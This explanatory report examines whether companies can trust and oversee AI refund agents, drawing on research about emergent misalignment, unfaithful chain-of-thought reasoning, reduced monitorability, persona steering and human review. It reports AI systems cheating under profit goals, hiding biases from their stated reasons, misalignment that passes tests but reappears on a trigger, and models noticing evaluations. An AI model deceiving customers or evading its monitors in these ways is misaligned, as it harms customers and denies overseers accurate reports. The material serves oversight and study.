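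Ordinary tests often miss the damage. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models scored as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Rao and colleagues ran a well-known test of whether a model gives in to harmful requests and found no strong sign of emergent misalignment, which appears mainly in bad answers to innocent questions. Okamoto and colleagues found that benchmark scores poorly predicted which chatbots would follow the regulations.

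Even tests designed to detect unintended changes can miss them. Most research on emergent misalignment relies on a single score from a handful of questions, often the same eight. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code that scored zero for misalignment on those eight questions, but their fuller test found more discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A retailer therefore learns little about how its agent treats customers from good answers to a few general questions about ethics.

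There is good reason to distrust a quick repair to a model that has started misbehaving. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to fix the problem, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick improvement largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied only one model.

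Domingues and colleagues reviewed other remedies and found that changes to the training method reduce emergent misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that some remedies only hide it, so that the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when something in the context triggers it. A refund agent repaired in this way might answer every test question well and still mislead customers whose messages resemble the old correspondence. For warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

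Prohibitions in the prompt also help. In the delegation experiments, they worked best when they forbade the specific kind of cheating in strong terms, but even then they usually didn't eliminate it. Writing them is also laborious, because somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct. For example, a rule against refusing valid claims wouldn't cover delaying them until the customer gives up.

Letting code decide the refund removes the most obvious risks, especially if code also inserts the policy cited in the reply. The agent could still discourage customers from applying or misreport their reasons, so the retailer should keep the profit goal out of the prompt. The agent can read messages and write replies without knowing that refunds cost the retailer money.

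### How common are these effects in current models?

The published evidence shows that side effects occur and that they are large in some models. It is much less useful for estimating how often a current model would mislead a customer over a small refund. The warmth study used models from 2024, the vending businesses were simulations that rewarded only profit, and the datasets used to produce emergent misalignment contain deliberately bad examples.

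An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give current models from several suppliers the same refund requests under a neutral prompt, a warm persona and a profit goal, each with and without an explicit rule against misleading customers. Some requests would contain a false belief about the policy, some a sad story, and some both. Where a supplier allows fine-tuning, the researchers would repeat each training run several times to separate the effect of the training examples from chance. They would publish how often each model refused valid claims, confirmed false beliefs and invented policies.

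The experiment has to be large, and larger still to detect rare misconduct. A company needs roughly 1,150 valid requests under each prompt to show reliably that a profit goal raises wrongful refusals from 2 to 4 percent. If an agent invents no policies in 300 test replies, its true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would affect 100 customers a month at a retailer that handles 10,000 requests a month. To lower that limit to ten customers a month, the retailer would need about 3,000 replies with no invented policies.

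## Can a company see why its agent decided as it did?

A retailer can test how often its agent makes mistakes. The agent would be easier to fix, and to defend to an angry customer, if the retailer could also see what led to a particular refusal.

### What the company can't inspect

A language model turns text into a decision by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. No single weight represents the refund policy or suspicion of a customer, so a company couldn't look up why the model refused a claim even if it could read every weight. Most retailers can't read the weights, because they only send text to a supplier over the internet and get text back.

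Some of the instructions may also be hidden from the company. Neumann and colleagues describe layers of authority, in which the supplier's core rules outrank the deploying company's prompt. A retailer that buys a finished agent from a software vendor may be adding its persona to instructions it has never seen. The supplier can change those instructions at any time, and suppliers rarely report how their prompts affect behaviour. If the refund agent suddenly becomes stricter, the retailer may not be able to tell whether the supplier changed the instructions or the model.

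Jordan Loewen-Colón, who teaches AI ethics, argues in Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* that until suppliers release their models' weights, training data and guardrails, outsiders can do little more than ask a model about itself. He and his colleagues asked nine models to rank their own values, but he warns that the same prompt can produce different answers. Contreras's finding that models describe themselves poorly is another reason to doubt those answers.

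The five-step refund design avoids much of this problem because code, rather than the model, makes the decision. The record shows the completed form and the rule that applied, so the company only has to explain why the model filled in the form as it did.

### What written reasoning leaves out

An agent's chain of thought may not tell a supervisor the real reasons for a refund. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways such text can mislead. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't.

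In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) looked for omissions in the reasoning of 12 models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 53.9 percent for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. A refund agent would face a similar hint if a customer mentioned that a supervisor thought the claim was fine.

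A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgements, but the answers may omit them simply because they are short. Either way, the gap matters because a company may see only the answer. Even Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the chain of thought of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

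Young's rates depend on the scoring method, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer, even if it didn't use the hint to reach that answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found similar omissions in tasks closer to business. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it rejected one version and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It called the ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection but said in the approval that creditworthiness outweighed it. A supervisor who read either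 decision alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

In most of the other combinations of model and fact that Arcuschin and colleagues list, the model openly cited the fact as a reason, so they set that fact aside.

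Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, both with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

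gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations reduced predictors' errors by between 11 and 37 percent. If a predictor's accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent, for example, its errors would fall by 8/30, or 27 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information that other models lack.

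But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. So a retailer can use explanations to look for patterns across many refund decisions, but it shouldn't treat a single explanation as proof of why a particular customer was refused.

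### Less to read in a newer model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did or what influenced it. In some of the tests, OpenAI changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to judge from the first model's chain of thought whether the change had affected the answer.

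The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, including more chains of thought that were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. The gap remained on a set of health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

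OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests that push the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol. But the shorter reasoning also appeared in ordinary tests, and Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Since deciding on a small refund takes little reasoning, agents built on newer models may write the least about such decisions.

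Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed some safety experts. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. Either way, a retailer would be unwise to build checks that depend on always being able to read a model's reasoning.

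### True reasons that don't help the customer

A customer who asks why the agent refused usually wants to know what to do next. Suppose a claim lacks both a receipt and a photograph, and the agent mentions only the receipt. The customer finds the receipt, applies again and is refused again because the photograph is still missing.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how well 20 models explain decisions made under rules from computer systems and US benefit programmes. One family couldn't get public housing because its assets were too high and it owned a suitable home. Gemma 4 12B correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. Among explanations that fully gave at least one true reason for a denial with several, 37 percent omitted enough that an applicant who fixed everything cited would still have been ineligible. The leading commercial models did much better,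 with 92 to 99 percent of their explanations naming enough to change the outcome.

When language models judged only whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. So a retailer should instead check whether following an explanation's advice would work. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules. In the refund design, the code can list every condition the claim fails, and the model can put the list into friendly words.

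### Measuring a trait inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Persona vectors, the directions that researchers use to steer a model's traits, come from these numbers. A team that included Anthropic researchers published the method in 2025, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied it to a small Llama model. For generosity, the steps would be:

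1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts, such as "Be generous to customers" and "Be strict with customers". *Neural Transparency* used five pairs for each trait.
2. Ask the model the same questions under every prompt. This produced 400 answers in the study.
3. Rate how strongly each answer shows the trait. Keep answers to the generous prompts that score above 50, and answers to the strict prompts that score below 50.
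4. Average the activations over each answer, then over all the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the strict average from the generous average. The result is the persona vector.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the generous average is (3, 1) and the strict average is (1, 2), the persona vector is their difference, (2, −1). A company can monitor a new reply by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in the vector and adding the results to get a score. The generous average scores 5 and the strict average scores 0. A reply with activations (2, 1) scores 3, slightly closer to the generous score.

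A developer can steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector while the model runs. Adding half of it to (2, 1) gives (3, 0.5), which scores 5.5. Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this can suppress unwanted traits that fine-tuning has introduced.

Steering works much better for some traits than for others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested it on 53 traits in two open models. Nine of the traits concerned work as an agent, such as being goal-oriented or ethical. The models already scored high on all nine, which left little room for improvement, and the strongest steering raised those scores by less than 4 points out of 100 on average. Steering had its largest effects on faults such as exaggeration, invented facts and sycophancy. Persona vectors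 may therefore be more useful for catching a refund agent that has begun to flatter customers than for making a diligent agent more diligent. A full set of measurements took about ten hours of GPU time per trait. The scores came from a language model that judged written replies, so they don't show how steering would affect payments.

### The assistant axis

Anthropic researchers have also looked for a way to measure whether a model is still behaving like its usual assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. The assistant axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average across all the roles, so a high score along it means the model is behaving much as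 its developer trained it to.

The researchers followed the score through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed in the normal range when users wanted help with code or writing, and fell when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest message predicted the score well, which suggests a model can return to its usual character when the subject changes. Most refund requests are practical, bounded tasks, so they should cause little drift, though a long exchange with a bereaved customer might cause more.

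Lu and colleagues also prevented the score from falling below a floor:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), *h*·*v* is the score and *τ* (tau) is the floor. If the floor is 5, the formula adds 3 units along the axis when the score is 2 and leaves the activations unchanged when it is 6. In two of the models, this adjustment cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent without reducing performance on tests of ability. But the experiment didn't cover business decisions, and a model can refuse a valid claim while still sounding like an assistant.

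These methods all need access to the model's activations, which suppliers of closed models don't normally provide. A retailer could run an open model itself and hire someone to take the measurements, or press its supplier to report them. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. Even with such a monitor, a high generosity score on the crushed-box request would not prove that generosity caused the payment. To test that, someone would have to steer the model away from the trait and run the request again.

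### Changing one fact

A retailer can test what affects its agent's decisions without seeing inside the model. It can run an old request twice, changing only one detail the second time. Under a 30-day policy, moving the delivery date so that the claim arrives on day 31 instead of day 29 should change the decision, but adding spelling mistakes should not.

Arcuschin and colleagues count how many decisions flip in each direction. Suppose the retailer prepares a formal and an informal version of 1,000 requests. The agent approves 45 requests only in the formal version and 15 only in the informal version, so formal writing raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. Chance alone would split the 60 flips this unevenly less than once in 1,000 tests. Writing formality was one of the unmentioned influences that the researchers found.

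The same approach can test a reason the agent gives. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates, such as films in a quiz question, and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again, using an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control. In one of three versions of the experiment, the missing fact clearly changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference could have been chance.

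The clearest result was that adding the irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile increased how often that candidate was chosen by more than adding it to another candidate's profile did for that other candidate. So if the refund agent asks for a photograph and pays after receiving one, the photograph may not be the reason. The retailer should also test the agent with something irrelevant, such as a picture of the customer's kitchen.

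One weakness of these tests is that somebody has to think of the right fact to change. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest candidates after reading 30 cases, and it found some that earlier manual studies had missed, such as fluency in Spanish. But a fact may matter only in combination with others, and 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which audits hiring systems through controlled changes to résumés, cautions that its results don't establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

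Another weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research tested Astra in artificial situations designed to elicit deception. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 and 51 percent of samples. Old customer emails look like ordinary work, so a model should be less likely to take them for a test.

### Human clerks are opaque too

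Managers can't see how a clerk reaches a decision. They judge clerks by their results, and many people would say they should judge agents the same way. Those people are right that a company doesn't need a theory of the mind to employ someone, and a clerk's explanation of a decision, like an agent's, can leave out what drove it.

Questioning a clerk still has advantages over questioning an agent. A clerk can usually remember the case, and a manager can ask what would have changed the decision and hold the clerk to the answer next time. An agent asked about a decision a day later normally has only the record and writes a new explanation from it. A clerk may also be fired for lying about a refund, while an agent faces no penalty.

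Copies of an agent also share the same leanings, unlike a team of clerks. Suppose twenty clerks each handle 500 refund requests a month, half of them written informally, and one clerk approves informal requests 3 percentage points less often than formal ones. About eight customers a month lose a refund as a result. If an agent with the same leaning handled all 10,000 requests, 150 customers would lose one.

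However, a shared mistake is much easier to find. The retailer can give the agent the same email 1,000 times with one word changed, using separate sessions so that it has no memory of the earlier runs. A clerk would soon notice the repetition. The retailer can therefore learn more about what affects its agent's decisions than about what affects any clerk's, and one correction then applies to every later case.

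Managing by results also depends on past results predicting future ones. A clerk who has handled refunds well for a year will probably deal sensibly with an unusual claim, because people bring common sense from the rest of their lives. The failure of personas to carry over between games suggests that a model's good record is weaker evidence of how it will handle such a claim.

### When tests alone are enough

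The analogy with clerks therefore supports relying on tests only if the company runs the tests it couldn't run on clerks. The company should have tested the refund agent on a large random sample of real requests, plus extra examples of rare ones, and compared its decisions with answers that experienced clerks agreed were right. It should also have changed one fact at a time, to check that the facts in the policy affect decisions and that irrelevant ones, such as spelling or the customer's name, don't.

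These tests need many pairs of requests to detect small effects. If about 6 percent of decisions flip between two versions of a request, the retailer needs roughly 520 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect, and about 4,700 to detect a 1-point effect. If it receives 5,000 informal emails a month, even a 1-point effect would mean that 50 customers lose their refunds each month.

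The retailer also needs to be told about the supplier's changes in advance and be able to delay them until it has repeated the tests. Once the agent is live, clerks should decide a random sample of its cases without seeing its answers, to check that it performs as well as it did in the tests. OpenAI's system card says that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

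The potential harm from a single decision also matters. ITPro advises businesses to limit an agent's independent authority when they can't establish what information influenced an important outcome or which rule authorised it, but to let the agent keep handling work that is cheap and easy to reverse. A refund under 100 dollars fits that description if the customer can appeal, but refusing an insurance claim for urgent surgery doesn't, because the patient may be harmed before an audit finds the mistake.

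## Can people oversee thousands of small decisions, and who answers for them?

Spending two minutes checking each of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly decisions takes 333 hours, about the work of two full-time clerks. If clerks would take five minutes to decide each request themselves, checking everything uses up 40 percent of the time the agent was supposed to save. Most companies will want to check only some of the decisions, so they have to choose which mistakes they are willing to miss.

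### Four ways to watch the agent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three oversight roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. For the refund agent, a person over the loop would mostly check a random sample of decisions or watch the approval rate.

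If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 299 decisions has a 95 percent chance of containing an error, and reviewing it takes ten hours. Measuring how common errors are is harder than finding one. Three errors in 299 decisions are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or between 20 and 290 wrong decisions in a month with 10,000 decisions.

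Sampling also tends to miss rare but serious errors. Suppose the agent sends one customer's address to a stranger each month. A monthly sample of 299 has a 3 percent chance of including that case, so the retailer would take almost three years, on average, to find one.

Errors confined to one group are nearly as hard to find. Say 200 customers a month write in Portuguese. The agent gets 10 percent of their requests wrong and everyone else's right. The sample has a 45 percent chance of containing an error, and a single error would look like a one-off. The clerk could raise the chance to 95 percent by spending an hour checking a sample of 29 Portuguese requests, but the retailer would have to suspect the problem first.

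Clerks who review exceptions spend their time where trouble is likely, but they see only what the system flags. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on the reviewers' competence.

An alarm on the approval rate costs almost nothing to run. The agent decides about 333 requests a day, and if it normally approves half, the daily rate will vary by chance between 45 and 55 percent on 19 days out of 20. A new version of the model that approves 60 percent would stand out within a day or two. A drop of 2 points, which would deny refunds to 200 customers a month, would be too small to notice in the daily figures but would show up in the monthly total. The alarm can't detect wrongful payments and wrongful refusals that cancel out, and a rush of returned Christmas presents in January may set it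 off even if the agent is working as before.

| Method | Clerks' time per month | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 333 hours | Those that inattentive reviewers let through |
| Random sample of 299 | 10 hours | Rare ones, and those confined to a small group |
| Review of 300 flagged cases | 25 hours | Those the system didn't flag |
| Alarm on the approval rate | Almost none until it sounds | Small shifts, and errors that cancel out |

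The last three methods together take about 35 hours. Customers' appeals add some information without extra work, but they reveal only wrongful refusals, since nobody complains about an undeserved payment.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

These calculations assume that a clerk who looks at a wrong decision will recognise it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before each action. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work with it, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the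 same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

If the retailer's clerks were that inattentive, a sample of 299 decisions would have a 33 percent chance of exposing a 1 percent error rate, instead of 95 percent. They would need to check about 2,200 decisions to restore the 95 percent chance. At two minutes a case, a clerk reaches the fiftieth case in under two hours.

Clerks may well do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product, which now lets the automated check replace most permission prompts. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the testers or the check blocked a safe command. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that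 a company shouldn't assume its reviewers are attentive without testing them.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, though Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of habit. It is more revealing that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors, but people still seem to look more carefully at a proposal they can have an opinion about than at the hundredth request to run a command. A retailer might therefore get better oversight from its clerks by asking them once a week whether the agent should keep paying for crushed boxes than by having them approve each payment.

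In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used the product 750 times, as Blockchain News reports. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting as they got to know the product. The interruptions also don't show that users caught errors. And programmers have a stronger reason to watch than a refund clerk does, because they have to keep working with the code, while the clerk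 won't hear from most of the customers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Reviewers can also revert to their old habits, as judges in Kentucky did after first adjusting to the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool (Stevenson 2018, cited in the same work).

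*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving these reviewers meaningful help is difficult. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. That criticism also applies to Anthropic's experiment, so nobody has a good estimate of how many wrong refunds an experienced clerk would catch in ordinary work.

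### Does the agent's manner lower a reviewer's guard?

A confident or friendly persona could plausibly make this worse. A clerk may check a refund less closely when the agent writes "I've checked the order carefully and I'm happy to confirm the refund" than when it submits a bare form. The evidence is only indirect. People in Eder and colleagues' study preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and users of the weaker model in Anthropic's marketplace didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. Neither study tested whether changing the agent's persona affected how many errors people caught.

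The retailer could run that test in a day. It would give clerks 400 past decisions to check, 80 of them wrong. Half the decisions would include the agent's usual prose, and the other half would show only the order record, the completed form and the outcome. If clerks miss more errors when they see the prose, the retailer should hide it. It could reasonably hide the prose even if they don't, because clerks need the facts of the case, not the agent's opinion of its own work.

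### An airline and its chatbot

When an agent makes a mistake that nobody catches, the company generally has to answer for it. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with this policy.

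An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, for a total of 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

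The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada never said how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model. The chatbot gave information but made no decisions. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, which left open whether better-drafted terms could have protected the airline. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

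The reasoning still fits the refund agent closely. If the agent wrongly tells a grieving customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle and she relies on it, the retailer will struggle to blame the agent or to argue that the correct period was on another page. A warmer persona gives the retailer no defence, and may make it more reasonable for the customer to trust the answer.

### Laws written for automated decisions

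Some laws regulate automated decisions directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes on its own, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. According to European regulators' guidance, a token human check doesn't exempt a decision from the article.

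Refusing a 50-dollar refund rarely affects someone as seriously as refusing a loan, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover most of the refund agent's decisions. A customer could still argue that refusing money the retailer legally owes has a legal effect, however small the sum.

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into practical questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct the system's output in ordinary as well as exceptional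 cases.

The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system used in the listed fields counts as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants generally does, but one that decides whether to pay for a broken kettle doesn't. (A separate part of the Act, Article 50, does matter to the retailer. Customers have to be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, however human its persona.)

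Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" made from 1 January 2027 in seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company must explain the decision and the system's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, access to the primary evidence and the authority to change the decision, and must not "default to the system output".

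The Colorado law excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as customer service triage, that don't materially influence anyone's access to one of the seven fields. It doesn't cover an ordinary retail refund. But a routine decision can still be covered, because the law lists deciding claims as part of insurance. It would probably cover an agent that refuses small dental claims, even if the agent handled thousands a day.

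Nobody yet knows when Colorado will start to enforce these duties. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026) reports that the state had adopted its final rules but still had to obtain the attorney general's formal opinion and publish the rules. xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request to block it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the order also covers violations that occur before that date, although companies must still comply from 1 January.

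### Why small refunds fall outside, and what still applies

Lawmakers set these limits according to the type of decision and how badly it could hurt one person. That makes sense when decisions are considered individually, because a notice, a written explanation and half an hour of a trained reviewer's time cost little compared with a mortgage, but together could cost more than a 50-dollar refund.

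The limits mostly don't account for volume, though. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 valid claims a month at 50 dollars each, customers lose 120,000 dollars a year, but each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Moffatt persisted without a lawyer for 15 months to win 812 dollars, which few people would do for 50 dollars.

The customer's right to a refund doesn't depend on any of these special laws. If the retailer's terms give customers 30 days and the agent refuses a valid claim on day 12, the retailer has broken its contract, just as if a clerk had refused. Consumer law adds rights that the terms can't take away, such as EU customers' 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Jones Walker notes that even complying fully with Colorado's law is no defence under other laws. The retailer is therefore already liable for the agent's small mistakes, but customers put little pressure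 on it to find them, so it has to look for them itself.

### Naming an owner

If a company is responsible for an agent's decisions, its staff still need to know what each of them has to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which is met when a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who approves 240 decisions a day and can't change the refund policy or the prompt is not such a person. The head of customer service could be, if the job includes the power to change the rules, set the conditions for escalation and switch the agent off.

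The owner should also approve every edit to the persona prompt, because an adjective such as "generous" may change payments. HFS Research advised marketing chiefs to take charge of an agent's identity and tone, but the marketing department won't see the refund figures. The owner should also receive the supplier's notices about new versions of the model.

*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment of the system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The retailer could, for example, require the owner to investigate if the monthly sample of 299 contains seven or more errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, chance would produce that many only about once in 30 months. Recording the threshold in advance stops a busy manager from explaining away an awkward result.

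### Does a person in the loop add safety, or only someone to blame?

People who want a person in the loop argue that a clerk can notice things the rules don't mention, such as the date of a funeral. A clerk can also refuse a shameful instruction, which the machine agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments seldom did. A customer who has been refused can persuade a person to make an exception, if that person has the authority. The users who rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans show that people use their judgement when the question calls for it.

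Critics answer that companies often include a human reviewer for show. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and catches one error in seven makes the process look supervised, and then takes the blame for the errors they miss. The law can encourage this. California's new rules on automated decisions apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement, so a company can avoid them by involving someone. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, to prevent sham involvement, the rules require the person to understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. But a regulator would find it hard to tell from outside whether the person had analysed anything.

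Both sides describe real arrangements, and a company can test which one it has. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct testing. The retailer could add known wrong decisions to the clerks' ordinary queue and count how many they catch. It should also count how many right decisions they overturn. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and clerks catch 60 percent, they fix 120. If they also overturn 1 percent of the 9,800 right ones, they create 98 new errors, so 333 hours of work remove a net 22 errors. If the clerks caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would fix 27 and leave the retailer with 71 more errors than it started with.

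The same test helps with a dispute in Colorado about what makes human review meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that commenters at an October hearing on the state's rules disagreed about whether it depends on the review's independence and quality or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome. How often reviewers change outcomes is weak evidence by itself. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of them, but a reviewer who never reads them might do the same, and planted errors would show which reviewer is which.

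To settle the question more generally, researchers would need to randomly assign real requests to three groups: an agent working alone, an agent that needs a clerk's approval for every decision, and an agent whose decisions are checked automatically, with exceptions escalated to a person. Experienced clerks who didn't know which group a request came from would judge the results. Detecting a fall in errors from 2 percent to 1 percent takes about 2,300 requests in each group, which the retailer handles in three weeks. The experiment should also record whether the company responded to each mistake by changing a rule, prompt or threshold, which would show that the person was part of a working control, or only by reprimanding the clerk, which would show that the critics were right about that company.
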